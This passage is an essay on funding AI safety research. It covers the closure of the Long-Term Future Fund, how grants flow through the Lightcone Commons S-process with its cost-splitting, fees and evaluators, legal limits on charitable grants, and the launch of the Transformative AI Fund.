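Stein-Perlman advises new grantmakers to stay somewhat "muggable", because otherwise they will miss some great opportunities, but to sacrifice a little value so that people don't learn to exploit them. He is especially wary of projects whose whole plan is to give power to a dubious person and hope for the best. Funding a theorist who asks for a salary and posts the proofs online requires much less trust.

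### Legal and reputational cost

An evaluator may refuse a project they consider excellent and honest because funding it would create legal problems. A charity has to show that its money serves a charitable purpose. When it funds another registered charity, the recipient shares that duty, but when it funds a student or a company, it has to do more of the checking itself. Charity law also restricts political activity, so policy-related work needs more care.

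CEA could easily accommodate most LTFF grants, according to the fund's closing announcement, but the legally awkward ones took a disproportionate amount of time. Over the years, the outgoing lead began to decide which grants to consider based on what CEA could manage. The lead thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA but no longer wanted to make it themselves.

CEA's legal check was supposed to come after the managers had judged a project, but the lead was already anticipating it. If a manager never seriously considers a project, there is no score or refusal for anyone to review later. The managers had sometimes passed awkward grants to private donors, but they could do that only with projects they had looked at.

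SFF's recommenders evaluate applications but don't pay the grants, draw up agreements or answer for the charity's accounts, so they have less reason to avoid applicants who are legally awkward to fund. Legal difficulties can still stop a grant later. Since 2019, SFF has warned in its announcements that some recommended grants may not happen if they prove too difficult or slow to finalise, and it doesn't identify the ones that failed for this reason.

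SFF has also tried to limit eligibility in advance. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, SFF recently introduced confusing rules meant to keep it from funding many "advocacy" projects. The author complained that the rules wasted evaluators' time, left applicants uncertain and could exclude good grants. SFC's reply corrected several other points but did not address this one. Another recommender in the round did not name their own greatest concern, but wrote that SFF had suggested waiting to discuss it until SFF settled a final policy in September 2026.

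The limit can't be an objection to advocacy as such, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals in its 2026 theme rounds. The limit also fits badly with Tallinn's priorities, since someone would have to persuade governments to adopt most of the restrictions he favours.

### Bad ideas, awkward ideas and alignment theory

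To tell a bad project from one that is only awkward to fund, a funder can ask whether the objection would disappear if someone else paid. The unilateralist's curse applies to projects whose value is the same whoever carries them out. If a careful charity refuses a project because it would do harm, and a private donor then funds it, the harm still happens, and this is an instance of the curse. If the charity refused because it can't easily pay a student in another country, the donor has solved the problem. When funders share only the fact that they refused a project, the next funder may mistake an administrative difficulty for a warning.

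Funders have little reason to refuse most speculative alignment theory on grounds of harm. A theory of how an ideal agent forms concepts will usually have no effect if it is wrong. It might help people build more capable AI if it is right, which is a reason to ask the theorist about publication plans. A charismatic but mistaken theorist can also draw talented newcomers away from better work, and that harm won't appear in the grant table.

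People in any field can have hidden faults of character or competence, so recommenders should ask about theorists as they would about anyone else. They should discount only other funders' doubts about the research agenda.

Many theorists work alone, a common legal obstacle to funding, but a fiscal sponsor can usually receive the money for them. MIRI is the exception, because a rule against advocacy could exclude it over its leaders' current requests to governments, even though these are unrelated to its theory.

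## Fund managers inside an S-process: the Lightcone Commons

In August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they would close the fund and give away most of its remaining money through the Lightcone Commons, an S-process that Habryka, one of the managers, had recently launched. Under the LTFF's rules, a manager's favourite project could be rejected because two colleagues scored it 1. On the Commons, that manager can recommend the project alone and needs only a funder who trusts the recommendation.

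### Why the managers closed the fund

Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, gave his own explanation for the closure and warned that other managers might disagree with parts of it. One of his reasons was the legal strain on CEA. He also doubted the common view that AI safety philanthropy mainly lacks people with time to evaluate grants. Funders were already asking how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the harder task was to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate. The managers had also found work in the field that seemed more valuable than reading small applications, and he gave Habryka's work on the Commons as an example.

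Money from AI companies already pays for much unusual alignment work. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Shapira describes him as one of its largest shareholders.

After the managers left, CEA could have hired a new team under the old name. Parikh opposed that because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so new managers would inherit a reputation, good or bad, that they had not earned. His argument is strong for a fund where one person's opinion decided most grants. A donor who gave to the LTFF because Habryka or Parikh could recognise a good independent theorist had no reason to expect the same of their successors.

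### The last of the money

The managers kept control of up to three quarters of the balance, which they planned to spend mainly in the first Commons round. The rest was to start the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF), a new fund at CEA. Its head, Lowe Lundin, could make recommendations about the managers' share, but the managers made the final decisions.

TAIF reported a seed grant of about $1 million. If that was the promised quarter, the LTFF had about $4 million left and its managers controlled about $3 million. Habryka expected only about $2 million from the LTFF. The managers may have planned to spend some of their share elsewhere, and all these figures are rounded.

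| Expected funder, first Commons round | $ million |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, if others gave at least 10 | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Anonymous donor | 3 or more |
| Another anonymous donor | 2 or more |
| LTFF | about 2 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) | about 2 |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about 0.2 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about 0.1 |

The list adds up to about $24 million, near the top of the $15 million to $25 million that Habryka forecast. Parikh also runs the ARM Fund, so the two funds he led supplied about a sixth of the total. Without Moskovitz's $5 million, the other donors' minimum pledges came to about $9.3 million, which would not have met Tallinn's condition. Every funder could still withdraw.

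Where they had permission, the managers also moved almost all of the LTFF's applications to the Commons. A theorist who had applied to the LTFF, which had a few million dollars, could now reach Tallinn and Moskovitz without writing a new application.

### How funders share a bill

On the Commons, each participant writes a funding order, a ranked plan for spending money as if nobody else were giving any. An evaluator might fund project Alpha until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar to Beta, then fund both until a dollar to Gamma does as much good, and so on. Funders can rank evaluators in the same way, and can also fund projects directly. An order contains much the same information as a set of marginal value curves, because the curves affect grants only by determining when their author would switch to another applicant.

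When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose funder P would support a project up to a total of $100,000 and funder Q up to a total of $150,000. If their budgets are equal, each pays half of the first $100,000 and Q pays the last $50,000 alone.

| Case | P pays | Q pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Q's budget is three times P's | $25,000 | $125,000 |
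| Equal budgets, but P leaves the project out | $0 | $150,000 |

The rule splits a project's cost among the people who admit they want to fund it, but it can't make them admit it. In the last row, P saves $50,000 by hiding an interest in the project, which still gets its full grant because Q pays for everything.

The platform discourages this in two ways. Participants normally see one another's funding orders, and they may respond whenever a funder changes a budget or an allocation. The round also ends only when every funder has approved the result. Q would see that P had dropped the project, but could not easily tell whether this was a trick or a change of mind. If funders kept changing their orders in response to one another, Habryka would negotiate a compromise or remove a funder, which he thought very unlikely.

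The same rule applies to evaluators, and it helps a specialist whom funders trust with little money. Suppose a specialist directs $500,000, a generalist directs $4 million, and both would give a theory group $90,000. The specialist pays only a ninth of the grant, or $10,000, leaving more money for other theorists. If the generalist doesn't want to fund the group, the specialist can still make the grant but has to pay the full $90,000.

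### What changes from SFF's rounds

Habryka based the Commons on SFF's process and meant to keep nearly all its features. But the changes he lists in *Lightcone Commons* remove several of the rules that had caused trouble for unusual applicants.

| | SFF main round, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Speculation Grant or, rarely, whitelisting | Any application; evaluators can also recommend people who never applied |
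| Form | One long form | Four required sections, editable after submission |
| Evaluators' reading | Skim about 200 applications, give opinions on 50 | No required reading |
| Meetings | Required | Optional |
| Tracks | Main, freedom, fairness | None |
| Matching pledges | Raise the evaluation | No special treatment |
| Individuals | Must find a fiscal sponsor | The platform sponsors work that qualifies as charitable |
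| Frequency | Once a year | Every three months |

On the form, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some logistical details. A theorist with no staff could fill it out in an evening and add a new result later.

Groups with few other donors should benefit from the change to matching pledges, since they no longer miss a boost by not asking for a pledge. Habryka doesn't expect many applicants to ask for pledges on the Commons. If any do, the evaluators have to judge for themselves how much new money the pledge would attract.

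Losing the tracks could hurt conceptual work, because SFF's freedom recommenders supplied most of the money for it in 2025. On the Commons, a funder who wants similar results has to find people like them and rank them highly.

Funders can still organise a theme themselves. For example, Ought, a non-profit that the LTFF supported in 2019, sponsors a separate entrance to Lightcone Commons called *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Applications made through it also enter the standard round, unlike applications to SFF's theme rounds.

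Nobody on the Commons can veto another person's grant. Habryka can refuse to make a particular payment through Lightcone's own charity or company, and the law may require him to refuse, but a funder can then pay the grantee directly. An evaluator who thinks a grant is dangerous can only argue against it.

### Who reads a strange application

At launch, Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round: himself, Parikh, Mowshowitz, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Yafah Edelman of the research organisation Epoch AI, and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Yudkowsky and Soares know agent foundations about as well as anyone, but a theorist from another school, such as one who applies ecology to AI, has less reason to expect well-informed readers. Habryka hoped to recruit people with other backgrounds, including Rohin Shah, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, but they had not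 agreed to take part.

Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and Mowshowitz planned to do so. A theorist should therefore get a few careful readers instead of a dozen hurried ones. But if a project is outside every evaluator's expertise, none of them may read it. Habryka understood that at least one SFF recommender had always investigated each admitted application.

Lightcone's staff read every application, give it several ratings from one to five stars, tag its subject and attach a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether an AI wrote the text. The ratings don't exclude anyone, but evaluators have hundreds of applications and no duty to read them, so they will probably start with the highest-rated. A proposal that confused the staff could therefore go unfunded because no evaluator read it.

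A reader asked whether the staff would check only completeness and clarity or also judge a project's impact by their own criteria, and whether their ratings would significantly affect where the money went. Habryka didn't settle either question in the launch post. If the ratings measure impact, and evaluators sort by the average, the Commons will reintroduce the LTFF's averaging at an earlier stage, with fewer specialists voting. Evaluators who want to find unusual work would do better to look for applications on which the raters disagree.

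Direct grants let projects get money without waiting for the next round. A funder gives a trusted grantor a budget to spend immediately, much like the budgets of SFF's speculators. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the grantor's budget. Funders can also partly refill a grantor's budget when the projects they chose narrowly miss funding in the round, which lets grantors take some risks on unpopular agendas. Habryka kept direct grants small in the first round but hoped that most successful applicants would eventually get some money within two weeks.

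For other applicants, one commenter calculated a wait of two to five months and said this was slower than at other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that he had closed applications early only for the first round, so later waits should average about two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks.

Legal obstacles still prevent some applicants from being funded. Habryka warned that he had found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India. An independent researcher in India replied that Indian law restricts foreign donations but exempts payments for services, and asked whether the platform could pay for research under a contract. Habryka thought this was a fair point and promised to look into it.

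### What happened with Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone had run a similar open programme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023, with about five evaluators and Tallinn as the main funder. *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* invited individuals and projects without a charitable sponsor to apply, and Hack Club Bank acted as sponsor where necessary.

Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling about $150 million. Habryka thought he had found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and guessed he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants.

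A short form and open eligibility brought in far more good applications than Tallinn's money could cover. They also brought in theory groups such as Orthogonal.

The Commons has roughly twice as much money for its first round, but is equally open to applicants. If 600 applications arrive again, an evaluator who reads them all in the 60 to 80 hours that Habryka suggests as a minimum for a first round will have six to eight minutes for each, less than the nine minutes at SFF. Evaluators therefore need to be free to skip applications, and theorists depend on them to choose well which ones to skip.

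### Paying evaluators a share

Funders pay fees of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators who directed the money. Lightcone lowers the fees for very large donors. Seven evaluators who direct $20 million in a round would earn $400,000 between them, or about $57,000 each. That would be $700 to $950 an hour for 60 to 80 hours of work, though the true figure is lower because many evaluators will work longer and some funders will choose projects themselves.

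Pay at this level may persuade specialists to do a job that LTFF managers once did as volunteers. It also gives evaluators a reason to prefer large grants, because an evaluator with a budget of $2.9 million earns the same fee for making six grants of nearly $500,000 as for making 66 grants of $43,000, the LTFF's average. If all 66 recipients were strangers, checking them would take 330 extra hours at Habryka's minimum of five hours each.

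The fee also strengthens the temptation to please funders, which SFF's recommenders already face, because an evaluator entrusted with $500,000 less by a funder also earns $10,000 less. Some evaluators will care more about their reputation for finding what others miss, and a funder who rewards that reputation can largely cancel the effect, but the fee itself does not.

### Friends and former colleagues

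Lightcone agreed not to charge its fees on the LTFF's contribution, which saved the LTFF about $100,000 on $2 million. Parikh presented the waiver as a way to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest, since Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of Lightcone.

One reader of the closing announcement welcomed the plan but thought it left the more important conflicts of interest in place. The reader wrote that such conflicts are mainly about bias in who receives money, and that in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. They considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

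The waiver deals with the smaller problem. The Commons seems to have no equivalent of SFF's conflict rule. Habryka says it places no restrictions on which organisations evaluators may recommend, so Soares can presumably rank MIRI first, and each funder has to decide how much to discount that opinion. This removes a handicap for heterodox groups, but a grant to such a group may be weak evidence of what anyone else thinks of it.

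Habryka has an unusual amount of influence. He selects any evaluators the funders don't bring themselves, employs the staff who rate applications, recommends grants, settles disputes between funders and can decline to send a payment. Funders have some protection, because they can read nearly all the evaluations before committing any money, hire their own evaluators and leave at any time. Applicants can do little about an unfavourable rating except revise the application.

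### What the first round made public

Habryka had promised recommendations by about October 23, 2026. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced on its home page that the first round's grants were decided and had linked to a report on them.

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders may choose to publish the grants they made, and evaluators may publish their funding orders, which list each project and how much of the recommended sum it received. Evaluators who prefer privacy can keep their orders among participants. A published order would show which evaluators backed a theorist and how highly they ranked that person. SFF's tables don't show this because they give totals for whole tracks.

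Participants will gradually get a better record of evaluators' reasons than the public will. Evaluators can share written reasons with everyone on the platform, and from the second round they can read earlier comments about an applicant if the writers made them widely visible. SFF's panels had no such record. But a damaging comment about an unorthodox theorist could remain visible to evaluators in later rounds, and the theorist might never see it.

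### The Transformative AI Fund

TAIF took over the LTFF's role of accepting open applications from individuals and small projects, but with full-time staff. Lundin had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and had worked on AI in venture capital. When the fund launched, CEA was also hiring a programme officer to spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Parikh agreed to advise the fund.

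Lundin's team think the field lacks organisations more than money. They cite an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, far more than existing groups could absorb. New groups need small first grants, sometimes only $25,000, which many large funders don't make. The fund therefore expects most of its grants to be under $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000. Like SFF, it practises hits-based giving.

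The amounts are about right for a theorist who needs a year's salary. But the seed grant would pay for only about 23 grants at the LTFF's average size, so how much failure the fund can tolerate will depend on how much its donors will accept.

The new staff can probably answer applicants faster than managers with a few spare hours a week could. They may find it harder to judge theory, and will probably have to rely on advisers to assess heterodox mathematics. But a permanent team can learn over several years which advisers were right.

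The team promised to list public grants in a database and to publish quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. The reports are to include figures on the whole portfolio and explanations of some representative grants. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. TAIF's reports will therefore be selective from the start, as the LTFF's eventually became. If the staff choose ordinary examples, donors will learn how the fund handles typical applications but not how it decided on the strangest ones.
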